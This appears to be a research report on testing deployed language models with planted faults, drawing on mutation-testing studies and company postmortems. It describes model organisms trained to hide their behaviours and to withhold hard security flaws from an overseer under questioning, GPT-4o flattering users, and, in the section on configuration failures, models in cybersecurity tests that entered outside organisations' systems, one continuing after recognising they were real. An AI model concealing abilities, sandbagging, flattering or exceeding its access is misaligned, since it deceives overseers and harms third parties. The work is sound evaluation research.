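Kimi's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.3 to 5.5 percent after fine-tuning. The item-by-item comparison detects this rise clearly, at *z* = 4.3, but a company with no baseline could miss it. Under a rule like the pharmacy's, which fails an assistant for more than ten bad answers in 200, the model would fail in only about 54 percent of runs. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues think it unlikely that any of the shifts would lead a developer to discard the model or investigate it closely, but they did not test this by applying pass marks or asking developers.

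Some of the benchmarks were also too small to rule out a difference. InstrumentalEval has 76 prompts and the workplace simulations have 12 conditions, with one answer to each. The researchers tested only one model organism per base model after reinforcement learning. The main problem, which larger samples would not fix, is that benchmarks about harmful requests and common falsehoods don't give the model a company policy to break, so they fail what work on access-control policies calls the reachability condition.

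### Checking that the planted behaviour is present

A suite can only be blamed for missing a mutant if the mutant really misbehaves. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted model organisms with clearly visible behaviours for an experiment of their own, so they screened 13 from AuditBench. These were smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B, made with transcripts and the stronger training against confession. Kane and colleagues preregistered two criteria, meaning that they fixed them before collecting the results:

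1. On prompts written to trigger the behaviour, the model organism shows it more than 50 percent of the time.
2. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the model organism and the unaltered Qwen3-14B is above 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 models met both, including those that criticise AI regulation, invent references and defend the dignity of objects. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, agree with their mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russia, hide messages in training data, or write scoring rules that an AI could exploit.

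A model can fail the screen and still have the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had tested the Qwen versions with their own scenarios and reported that the behaviours were present. A model that flatters users 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the baseline, has changed but would fail the second criterion. Few companies would want to deploy a model that favours Russia in 30 percent of its answers, but it would fail the first criterion.

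As with inert mutants, the score can change a great deal depending on which mutants count. If a suite kills six of the seven mutants that passed and none of the other six, it scores 46 percent when all 13 count and 86 percent when only the seven do. Reporting how often each mutant misbehaves on its trigger prompts and whether the suite killed it lets readers see whether the suite missed obvious defects or only faint ones.

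A mutant can also have an unintended defect, and a suite may kill it because of that defect alone. After their first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. In 20 percent of them, the model continued past the end of its answer with an imaginary reply from the user. Almost all the affected models had received the stronger training against confession. This happened because on average 11 percent of the pairs in the training data mistakenly used a user's message as the example to imitate. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst affected model, the share of answers with an imaginary reply fell from 66 to 0.6 percent.

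### Three criteria for a useful model organism

Finke and colleagues propose criteria for models that deliberately withhold what they know. Their model organism looks for security flaws in short pieces of code. It reports the easy flaws, which a weaker model acting as the overseer would usually find too, and keeps quiet about the hard ones. They measure three properties:

- **Selectivity** is the share of easy flaws that the model reports minus the share of hard ones, when someone simply asks for the flaw.
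- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average share of hard flaws that the model reports, taken over seven ways of trying to get the information out of it.
- **Retention** is the share of hard flaws that it identifies correctly in its private reasoning. If retention is low, the model may have lost the ability to find them.

The table shows the share of hard flaws reported by the unaltered model and by the model organism after the first and last of its three training stages.

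| Way of asking | Unaltered model | After stage one | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain request | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of questioning by the overseer | 77% | 45% | 0% |
| A plain request after 64 steps of unrelated fine-tuning | 32% | 29% | 3% |

The finished version still reported 93 percent of the easy flaws, so its selectivity was 93 percent. Its robustness, averaged over all seven methods, was about 98 percent. However, after 512 steps of unrelated fine-tuning, it reported 40 percent of the hard flaws.

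A fixed suite of code samples with known flaws would kill both versions immediately, because the share of hard flaws reported falls from 71 percent to zero. The ten rounds of questioning matter to an overseer who doesn't know the answers and wants the model to provide them. Here too, detecting a difference is much easier than finding its cause.

Selectivity and retention are useful for mutants in general because they help rule out kills caused by side effects such as lost capability. Robustness is needed only to test whether a suite can detect concealment. If the pharmacy's assistant has lost its rule about children's doses, it will give a dose to any parent who asks. Training that mutant to resist questioning would make it less like the accident it is meant to represent.

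### What a fixed suite would need

AuditBench's behaviours show how specific a test may have to be. A suite can catch the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers only if it includes the same flawed proposal twice, once from a user who mentions working there and once from somebody else. It can catch the growing enthusiasm only if it includes conversations of several turns. Adding more single requests from anonymous users wouldn't reveal either behaviour. The pharmacy's tests therefore need to vary who is asking and how long the conversation has lasted, as well as the subject.

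Asking the assistant about its own faults is a poor substitute for testing it. Kane and colleagues trained five small models, each with a fault that appears only when the system prompt says that nobody will review the answers. They then tried ten techniques to get the models to reveal their faults, such as starting a model's answer with "Honestly, the real reason". The models described their faults no more often than controls without them. None of the techniques recreated the condition that triggers the fault. A deployer can avoid part of this problem by running the suite with the real system prompt and realistic customer details, and by including conversations both with and without signs of monitoring.

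Kane and colleagues also found a way to look for a fault without knowing its trigger. They fine-tuned each model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. Models that already had the behaviour were easier to train to show it. When 5 percent of the weights could change, this separated all five models from their controls, and with larger shares it separated the seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B. To use the method, testers must guess the behaviour and be able to fine-tune the model, and the researchers haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. It also can't replace testing what customers will see, since a model might learn a behaviour easily without showing it in normal use.

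An audit can supply prompts for a fixed suite. If an investigator finds that the pharmacy's assistant gives children's doses to anyone who claims to be a nurse, the tester can save that conversation, repeat it on the baseline and the mutant, and add it to the suite if it is a killing input. The suite can then check for the fault at every release without another audit. The investigator's later messages may depend on the answers it received, so the saved version should work even when the assistant words its replies differently. A single message containing the claim and the question is often enough.

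## How well artificial faults stand in for real ones in software and neural networks

Planted faults can leave traces that real ones wouldn't, so an audit that finds planted faults may still miss real ones. Researchers need real faults to check how well planted ones stand in for them, but few are on record for language models. Many more are on record for ordinary software, because developers keep the code from before and after each bug fix. This lets researchers run the same tests on a real bug and on mutants of the repaired program.

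### Real bugs in ordinary programs

Andrews (2005) compared artificial faults with real ones in programs that had large pools of tests and known faults, and concluded that mutants generated by mutation operators were similar to real faults. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, so testing a suite on them would underestimate how well it detects real faults.

The evidence from that study was narrow. Its largest program had 5,000 lines of C, and it covered 38 faults, according to the review of earlier work in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018). Namin and Kakarla later used the same program and faults, and found only a weak correlation between the share of mutants and the share of real faults that a test suite detects.

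Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied real bugs in five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines. They began with 1,179 updates that developers had marked as bug fixes. They kept a bug only if a test could reproduce it and they could separate its fix from other changes in the same update, which left 357. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that were identical except for one extra test that exposes the bug. They counted a bug as coupled to the mutants if adding such a test also killed at least one more mutant.

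By this definition, 73 percent of the bugs were coupled. But the added test often ran lines of code that no earlier test had run, and a test that reaches new code tends to kill mutants there whatever it checks. Such tests killed 28 more mutants on average, and the mutation score rose in 94 percent of cases. Tests that reached no new code killed only two more on average, and the score rose in 59 percent of cases. These last results are the better guide for a team whose tests already run all of its code.

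Just and colleagues then read the code of the 95 bugs that were not coupled. For 25 of them, a stronger version of an existing mutation operator would have produced a coupled mutant. In one of these, a programmer had looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and the usual operators don't swap one search function for a similar one. Another seven needed a new operator, such as one that removes the step that makes text safe to display on a web page. For the remaining 63, or 18 percent of all the bugs, they found no obvious operator that would produce a coupled mutant. A suite's mutation score therefore doesn't measure how well it detects bugs like these, even if it kills every mutant.

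People had noticed all 357 bugs and written a test for each. It is unknown whether mutants are coupled to bugs that nobody has noticed. Coupling also requires only one matching mutant, so it doesn't show whether a suite with a higher mutation score catches more bugs. To test this, Just and colleagues automatically generated 35,141 test suites. Mutation score correlated with the detection of real bugs more strongly than code coverage did.

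### Test suites of equal size

Papadakis and colleagues objected that suite size might explain this correlation. A larger suite kills more mutants and also finds more bugs, so the two would rise together even if mutants were nothing like real bugs. They studied 231 bugs from the same Java collection and 68 from C programs, using random test suites drawn from large pools of tests. Among suites of different sizes, most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Among suites of the same size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

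The number of tests alone predicted bug detection about as well as the mutation score did, though somewhat better for the Java programs and somewhat worse for the C programs. Combining the two improved the prediction, but only to moderate accuracy.

Part of the drop may be a statistical effect. Random suites of equal size tend to have similar mutation scores, and a correlation usually weakens when one of the quantities barely varies. Papadakis and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison in the same study, between the tenth of the suites with the highest mutation scores and all suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to find 138 of the 231 Java bugs and 59 of the 68 C bugs. The average improvement was 11 percent for Java and 46 percent for C. For the other 93 Java bugs, there was no good evidence that a high score helped.

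Both results make sense if only a few mutants matter for any one bug. For half the bugs, the tests that killed the closest mutant were nearly the same as those that exposed the bug, with a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1. But fewer than 1 percent of mutants represented a real bug well, so most of a mutation score reflects mutants unrelated to that bug. Suppose the pharmacy has 100 mutants and only one behaves like the failure it will have next month. A suite that kills 60 mutants may catch that one even if a suite that kills 90 misses it.

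### Mutants written by language models

If few mutants resemble real bugs, one remedy is to write more realistic ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared rule-based tools with language models on 851 real Java bugs. The table shows two rule-based tools, PIT and Major, and three ways of prompting a language model. LLMut is the researchers' own prompt, which includes six examples of real bugs.

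| Tool | Bugs matched by at least one mutant | Coupled mutants | Exact matches | Mutants that compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 23.5% | 10.1% | 100% |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 9.6% | 97% |
| BugFarm with GPT-4o | 58.6% | 47.9% | 8.4% | 74.1% |
| LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 52.0% | 11.8% | 68.1% |
| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 50.8% | 11.2% | 77.6% |

A mutant is coupled if at least one bug-exposing test kills it. It is an exact match if every bug-exposing test kills it and no other test does.

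The best language model tool matched far more of the bugs than either rule-based tool, but its mutants were hardly more likely to be exact matches. Its advantage is therefore mainly that it produces relevant mutants for more bugs. The choice of model and prompt also matters a lot. With the same prompt, StarChat, an older and smaller model, matched only 38.5 percent of the bugs, fewer than PIT.

A language model might also do well because it saw the bugs in training. To check, Wang and colleagues included 246 bugs from programming contests held between March and June 2024, after GPT-4o's training cutoff. With the LLMut prompt, GPT-4o matched 85 percent of these bugs and Major matched 56 percent, so memorisation doesn't explain the difference.

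More than a fifth of the mutants from the best tool did not compile. The compiler rejects these automatically, but a system prompt has no compiler, so a tester who asks a language model for realistic prompt edits has to find the unusable ones by running or reading them.

A seeded fault can also look like a real one but behave differently. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, distinguish similarity in code from similarity in behaviour. A mutated prompt might read like something a careless colleague would write, but fail on different requests from those a real mistake affects.

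### A formula for realism

It is easier to measure whether two faults behave alike than whether they look alike. Suppose the pharmacy once had a real failure because somebody put a faulty ibuprofen leaflet into the assistant's knowledge base. The tester wants to know how closely the mutant without the rule about children's doses resembles that failure. For each test, the tester estimates a detection probability, the share of paired runs in which the baseline passes and the altered system fails. The figures in this example are invented.

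| Test | Mutant | Real failure | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen dose for a six-year-old | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Paracetamol dose for a fifteen-year-old | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Order for fifty packs of paracetamol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

realism = sum of the smaller probabilities ÷ sum of the larger probabilities = 0.8 ÷ 2.0 = 0.40

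The result is 1 if every test detects the mutant and the failure equally often, and 0 if no test detects both. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, use this formula together with a one-directional measure called coupling strength:

coupling strength = sum of the smaller probabilities ÷ sum of the mutant's probabilities = 0.8 ÷ 1.5 = 0.53

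Coupling strength measures the extent to which the tests that kill the mutant also detect the real failure. It leaves out the blood pressure question, which only the failure affects. A mutant with detection probabilities of 0.4, 0, 0.25 and 0, half the failure's, would have a coupling strength of 1 but a realism of only 0.5.

Both results depend on the tests. If the suite had four questions like the first instead of one, the realism of the original mutant would rise from 0.40 to 3.2 ÷ 4.7, or 0.68, even though the mutant and the failure were the same. Realism should therefore be measured on a varied set of tests, preferably one written without the mutants in mind.

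### Real faults in small neural networks

Ahmed and colleagues applied these measures to neural networks. Real faults are scarce there too. An earlier study they cite could reproduce only about 3 percent of the relevant reports on GitHub and Stack Overflow. They started with 221 faults from four published collections and kept 86 that they could run. Nineteen were faults in training data, such as missing values and duplicates, and 67 were faults in training programs, such as an unsuitable loss function. All the networks are classifiers, and the deepest has 29 layers.

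The researchers compared mutants from DeepCrime, which seeds defects before training, with mutants from DeepMutation++, which seeds them afterward. They called these pre-training and post-training mutants, but "pre-training" here does not mean the language model training stage of the same name. They trained the repaired network, the faulty network and each DeepCrime mutant five times, and calculated detection probabilities from the five pairs. They ran DeepMutation++ at its default strength and at several stronger settings.

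| | Pre-training mutants | Post-training mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Faults for which this kind had the higher median coupling strength | 56 of 86 | 30 of 86 |
| Faults for which this kind had the higher median realism | 64 of 86 | 22 of 86 |
| Median coupling strength of the best mutation operator | about 0.60 | about 0.50 |
| Median realism of the best mutation operator | about 0.25 | about 0.18 |

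The differences between the two kinds are statistically significant on both measures, but neither kind is very realistic. Even with the best mutation operator, a typical mutant shared only about a quarter of its detection pattern with the real fault.

The count of faults somewhat favours the pre-training mutants, because Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for them. They did so because DeepCrime more often produced a few exceptionally realistic mutants. But DeepCrime made a median of 153 mutants per fault, compared with 30 or 16 for DeepMutation++, and a tool that makes more mutants will produce more exceptional ones by chance. The significance tests compare medians, so this problem doesn't affect them.

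The comparison doesn't explain why the pre-training mutants did better. Only DeepCrime bases its mutation operators on real faults, so the advantage could come from seeding defects before training, from choosing defects that developers really introduce, or from both. This matters for language models because a tester can usually imitate a known mistake but can't usually afford to retrain the model from scratch.

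Some of the overlap may also come from images that are hard for any network, rather than from the defects. Even a retrained copy of the repaired network would get some of these images wrong, and realism rises when a mutant and a faulty network both fail on them. Calculating the realism of an unaltered, retrained copy would show how large this effect is.

Mutants of both kinds were least realistic for the data faults, where realism stayed below 0.4. Weakened fine-tunes, which are meant to represent the effects of bad training data, may therefore be unrealistic too. However, the networks in this study are much smaller than a language model, so the figures themselves probably don't apply to one.

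In a few cases the measures failed because the tests were too easy. One fault came with only twenty training examples, and every DeepCrime mutant answered everything correctly while the faulty network's accuracy was about 60 percent. The mutations had no effect on the results of the available tests, so the mutants' low realism is weak evidence about the mutation operators that made them.

### Resistance

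A realistic mutant may still be so easy to kill that every suite catches it. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, therefore add a measure of resistance, which is high if few tests kill the mutant and if those tests rarely kill other mutants:

resistance = (1 − *S*) × (1 − *G*)

*S* is the probability that a test detects the mutant, averaged over all tests. *G* is a weighted average over the same tests. Each test's value is its average probability of killing a mutant, taken over all mutants, and its weight is how often it detects the mutant in question. A mutant that no test detects gets a resistance of 0, since it may be equivalent.

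For the mutant in the table above, *S* is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375. If the question about the six-year-old kills 70 percent of all mutants on average and the question about the fifteen-year-old kills 20 percent, *G* is (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) ÷ 1.5 = 0.5, and resistance is 0.625 × 0.5, or about 0.31. Adding 196 tests on other subjects would raise resistance to about 0.5. *S* should therefore be calculated only from requests that concern the altered rule, as should the failure rate used to filter out trivial mutants.

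A mutant's resistance to being killed was largely unrelated to its realism. Ahmed and Makedonski found that, in each of three fault collections, between about 19 and 25 percent of the DeepCrime mutants were at or above the median on both measures, close to the 25 percent expected if the two were unrelated. Choosing the mutants that are hardest to kill is therefore not a way to find realistic ones.

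They then used both measures to reduce the number of mutants. They grouped similar settings of each mutation operator into 123 families, such as "delete 5 to 15 percent of the training data", and kept the 51 families in which at least a quarter of the mutants were above the median on both measures. On a fourth collection, which they had not used for the selection, keeping only these families cut the number of mutants by 55.6 percent, from 4,939 to 2,194. Median resistance and realism hardly changed, and the share of mutants above the median on both rose from 22.1 to 26.6 percent.

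A tester could get most of that saving without the measures. A random selection of 2,194 mutants would also leave the medians about the same, and would contain about 485 mutants that are high on both measures, which are the most useful ones. The selected families contain about 584 of these, so the selection helps a tester with a limited budget somewhat, but it loses nearly half of the roughly 1,090 in the full set.

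The method also needs real faults, because the realism of mutants is judged by comparing them with real faults. A deployer that has never recorded a failure can estimate the resistance of its mutants but not their realism.

### Error seeding

Error seeding is an older use of planted faults, and its purpose is to estimate how many real faults remain in a program. Suppose a team plants 20 faults and gives the program to testers who don't know where they are. The testers find 15 of the 20, along with six faults that nobody planted. If they find real faults at the same rate of 75 percent, those six are 75 percent of the total:

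estimated real faults = real faults found × faults planted ÷ planted faults found = 6 × 20 ÷ 15 = 8

Two real faults would then remain. This calculation assumes that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. The next table shows how many real faults there would be if that assumption were wrong. The team's estimate is 8 in every row because the team sees only the 15 planted faults and 6 real faults it found.

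| Chance of finding each real fault | Real faults, if the testers found six | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 1 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 25% | 24 | 18 |

The estimate of the number of real faults is off by the ratio of the two detection rates. If real faults are a third as likely to be found as planted ones, the team will estimate about a third of the true number, and the program will seem safer than it is. Andrews found that faults planted by hand were harder to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too high.

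The estimate is also less certain when few faults are planted. If tests find 15 of 20 planted faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 53 to 89 percent, so the estimated total number of real faults ranges from about 7 to 11. Planting more faults narrows this range but doesn't correct for planted faults being easier or harder to find than real ones.

AuditBench shows how large such a difference can be. The investigator's success rate was about 51 percent on one group of models and 22 percent on another with the same planted behaviours. If an investigator had also found six real hidden behaviours, a tester would estimate a total of about 12 using the first rate and about 27 using the second. The planted results would not show which rate, if either, applies to real behaviours.

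### Targets and substitutes

Ahmed and Makedonski distinguish two roles for mutants. A mutant can be a target that testers write a test to catch, or a substitute for a real fault, used to estimate how many real faults the tests would catch.

A mutant used as a target for new tests needn't resemble any past fault. Perhaps nobody at the pharmacy would ever raise the paracetamol limit to ten packs, but the five-pack order that kills that mutant could later catch a new model that has become careless about quantities. How hard a mutant is to kill matters more here than how realistic it is, because a mutant that every suite kills doesn't lead to any new tests. The results of Papadakis and colleagues support this use, since among suites of the same size, those with the highest mutation scores found more of the real bugs.

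To stand in for real failures, mutants have to be about as easy to detect and include each kind of failure in roughly the same proportion. If real failures are often easy to catch, easy mutants are as useful as hard ones, and removing the easy ones would make the test suite look worse than it is.

Suppose the pharmacy's suite kills 36 of 40 mutants. The four survivors are good targets for new tests, and the pharmacy can start writing those tests without knowing whether the mutants are realistic. But it can't claim from this score that the suite would catch 90 percent of real failures. To estimate that, it would need to know how often the same tests detect failures that really happened. The weak correlations in ordinary software and the low realism of artificial faults in neural networks are both reasons to expect a different figure.

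## Real configuration failures compared with seeded defects

The evidence on the realism of seeded defects comes from ordinary programs and small neural networks. For language models in public use, testers can use companies' published accounts of their own failures, which usually describe what changed and often explain why the tests missed it. The ten failures compared here happened at xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic between February 2025 and July 2026, and the company responsible acknowledged each one. Five made answers worse without making them dangerous, but safety tests could miss a change in the same way that quality tests do.

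### Instructions that somebody added

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change once users reported it (The Decoder, 2025).

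Euronews (2025) compared Grok's answers to a request to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. With the instruction in place, Grok answered that it lacked the data to be sure but that Musk was "a notable contender". After the instruction was removed, it simply named Musk. A grader that searched for his name would have passed both answers.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that on May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised addition to the prompt. Almost any ordinary question could have exposed this defect if the grader checked answers for relevance. But xAI also admitted, in the statement quoted by VentureBeat, that the change had bypassed its review process, and a test suite can't stop a change if nobody runs the suite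 on it.

In July 2025, the added text came from xAI's own software. An update to the code that supplies Grok's instructions restored a set that xAI had already discarded. Grok posted antisemitic comments, and xAI disabled it on X about 16 hours after the update. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said it ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. These pointed to three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One stated that Grok was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and the other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

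Most companies would accept those last two instructions for a social media assistant. In a thread full of hate speech, however, matching the tone meant joining in, so a test would have needed the earlier posts as well as a question. xAI wrote that it normally tests Grok from end to end before a release, but it did not explain whether this update went through those tests. The restored lines may not be the whole cause either. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) pointed out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

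An added instruction can also be well meant. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later removed lines from the prompt and ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

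A drop that small is hard to detect. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80 to 77 percent, for example, requires about 2,900 answers from each version, according to the formula for pooled answers. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to this prompt. In Marketplace's *Small tweaks to AI prompts can have significant impacts on output* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI at Princeton, had recommended testing every prompt change before release because small edits can have large effects.

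### Changes that looked harmless one at a time

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to the use of memory, newer data and user feedback, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, the part of the training score that had limited flattery.

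OpenAI had run automated tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery. The users in the trial liked the new version, but this was weak evidence, because the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and OpenAI had used the same kind of ratings to train the update. Some experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were good, and began withdrawing it three days later.

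In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround because the company's servers sometimes dropped the most probable next word. They removed it in August 2025, when they rewrote the code and believed they had fixed the root cause. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the removal exposed another fault that the workaround had been hiding, in the compiler that prepares the code for Google's chips. A deployer takes a similar risk by deleting a rule that seems redundant.

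The misconfigured test environments of 2026 also combined two settings that can each be acceptable, a prompt telling the model that it had no internet access and an open internet connection. The prompt would have been accurate in a sealed environment, and some evaluations give a model internet access on purpose. Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills, ran the environments for Anthropic, and the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The combination led models to treat real systems as part of the exercise, and they gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six where this happened. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs with an open connection, so the review doesn't yield a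 failure rate.

The configuration only partly explains the failures. One model continued after recognising that the systems were real, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. A mutant that turned such an instruction back into a claim would probably have no effect unless someone had also left the internet connection open.

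In August 2026, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a similar incident had occurred. Meta said in a statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test. Both companies used the same evaluator, so the two incidents are not independent evidence of how common this error is.

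### Faults that depend on more than the prompt

No input reliably killed the compiler fault. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could fail once and then succeed.

At first, another of Anthropic's faults affected too few requests for a test suite to detect. From August 5, 2025, 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. If each request had the same independent chance of being misrouted, two or three prompts in a suite of 300 would have been misrouted on average, and none in about 9 percent of runs. A routine change on August 29 raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic ran benchmarks and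 spot checks and released changes to small groups first, but it concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A third kind of condition is time. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard the model's earlier reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code should have done this once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so the model repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. A suite of single prompts could not have caught the bug, nor could a suite of long conversations without a pause of more than an hour.

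A training defect can also affect behaviour that the training did not target. In 2026, OpenAI investigated why ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI tells ChatGPT models to stop talking about goblins*. Gizmodo explains that a reward used to train a "nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, and the rest appeared in answers to users who had not chosen it. The mentions were mostly harmless, but a suite that tested only the nerdy personality would have missed a third of them.

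### Losses that the tests had shown

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program seem frozen. In internal tests, the change slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on April 7. InfoQ (2026) concluded that Anthropic's internal tests caught none of the three problems in Claude Code that spring. In this case, however, the tests had shown the loss of intelligence, and the company had misjudged how much it would matter.

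OpenAI made a similar trade-off in October 2026, when it changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. OpenAI's tests found more factual errors on all six measures than in the version from three weeks earlier, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, answers became about 12 percent shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On a harder version of HealthBench, the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

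The score on a mental health test also fell, from 51.73 to 48.68. The standard error for the new version was about 0.97. If the old version's was similar, the drop is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, enough to count as a kill under a statistical criterion with α = 0.05. OpenAI released the model anyway. The new version's factual error rates were still lower than the August model's, so whether the update counts as a decline depends on which model is the baseline.

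### The closest seeded defects

The table leaves out the goblins, which did little harm, and GPT-6 Luna, whose drawbacks OpenAI published with the release.

| Failure | What changed | Checks in place | Why they did not stop it | Closest seeded defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee added an instruction to ignore certain sources | Colleagues' approval | The employee did not ask for it | Insert a conflicting instruction |
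| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes, combined | Automated tests, expert testers, user trial | No launch test measured flattery, and OpenAI discounted the experts' doubts | Weakened fine-tune |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone added an instruction on a political topic | Review of prompt changes | The change bypassed the review | Insert a conflicting instruction |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code restored discarded instructions | End-to-end tests | Unclear whether xAI ran them on this change | Insert part of an old policy |
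| Claude, August 2025 | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Benchmarks, spot checks, gradual release | The fault affected few requests and the tests were noisy | Substitute a weaker model, for a few requests |
| Claude, August 2025 | Engineers removed a workaround | Benchmarks, spot checks, gradual release | The fault came and went | Remove one of two overlapping safeguards |
| Claude Code, March 4, 2026 | Less reasoning by default | Internal tests | Anthropic accepted the loss they showed | Change a number |
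| Claude Code, March 26, 2026 | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | Code reviews, automated tests, staff use | The bug needed an idle session | Truncate the prompt |
| Claude Code, April 16, 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of answers | Weeks of internal tests | The tests were not broad enough | Insert a conflicting instruction |
| Claude's test environments, April to July 2026 | Irregular's environments had internet access | Review of some transcripts afterwards | Nobody verified that the environment was sealed | Loosen a tool permission |

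Many of these matches are loose. Truncating a prompt removes text from every conversation, but the bug in Claude Code left most conversations intact. A weakened fine-tune usually comes from training on bad answers, but OpenAI was trying to improve GPT-4o.

Four of the ten failures came from adding text to a prompt, and none came from deleting a written rule. The two open-source tools for mutating prompts can both delete instructions, but neither inserts conflicting ones by default. A suite could therefore score 100 percent with either tool without being tested against the most common kind of failure in the table.

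Five of the ten failures began in the code or infrastructure around the model. A tester who edits a copy of the system prompt could imitate the restored Grok instructions but not the other four. If the suite sends requests straight to the model, it also skips the software that assembles the prompt, trims the conversation and chooses the server, so a fault in that software will not affect the results.

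Each failure suggests a mutation operator that the existing tools lack. A tester could append last year's rules to this year's, add a strict word limit, drop the early messages after a pause, or send one request in a hundred to a differently configured server. Combinations are harder to test, because 40 mutants form 780 pairs. A more practical approach is to test all the changes planned for one release together, and then again with each one left out. A release with four changes needs five altered versions, and comparing them can show which changes a failure depends on.

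### Replaying a past failure

Testers can also use the failure itself as a mutant. This resembles the studies of ordinary software that ran tests on programs from before and after a bug fix:

1. Recover the configuration from before and after the change, including the prompt as the model received it.
2. Separate the harmful difference from other edits made at the same time.
3. Apply that difference to the current deployment.
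4. Repeat the requests that failed originally, to check that the failure still occurs.
5. Run the suite on the current deployment and on the altered copy, and record which tests catch the difference.

Suppose the pharmacy once added "Keep every answer under 30 words", and the assistant stopped warning customers that ibuprofen can interact with blood pressure tablets. The old prompts show that the opening hours also changed that day, so the tester copies only the word limit into the current prompt. The tester then asks the original customer's question 20 times with the limit and 20 times without it. If the limit makes the warning disappear, the suite should catch this mutant. If the warning remains, the limit no longer causes the failure in the newer model, and missing the mutant shouldn't lower the suite's score.

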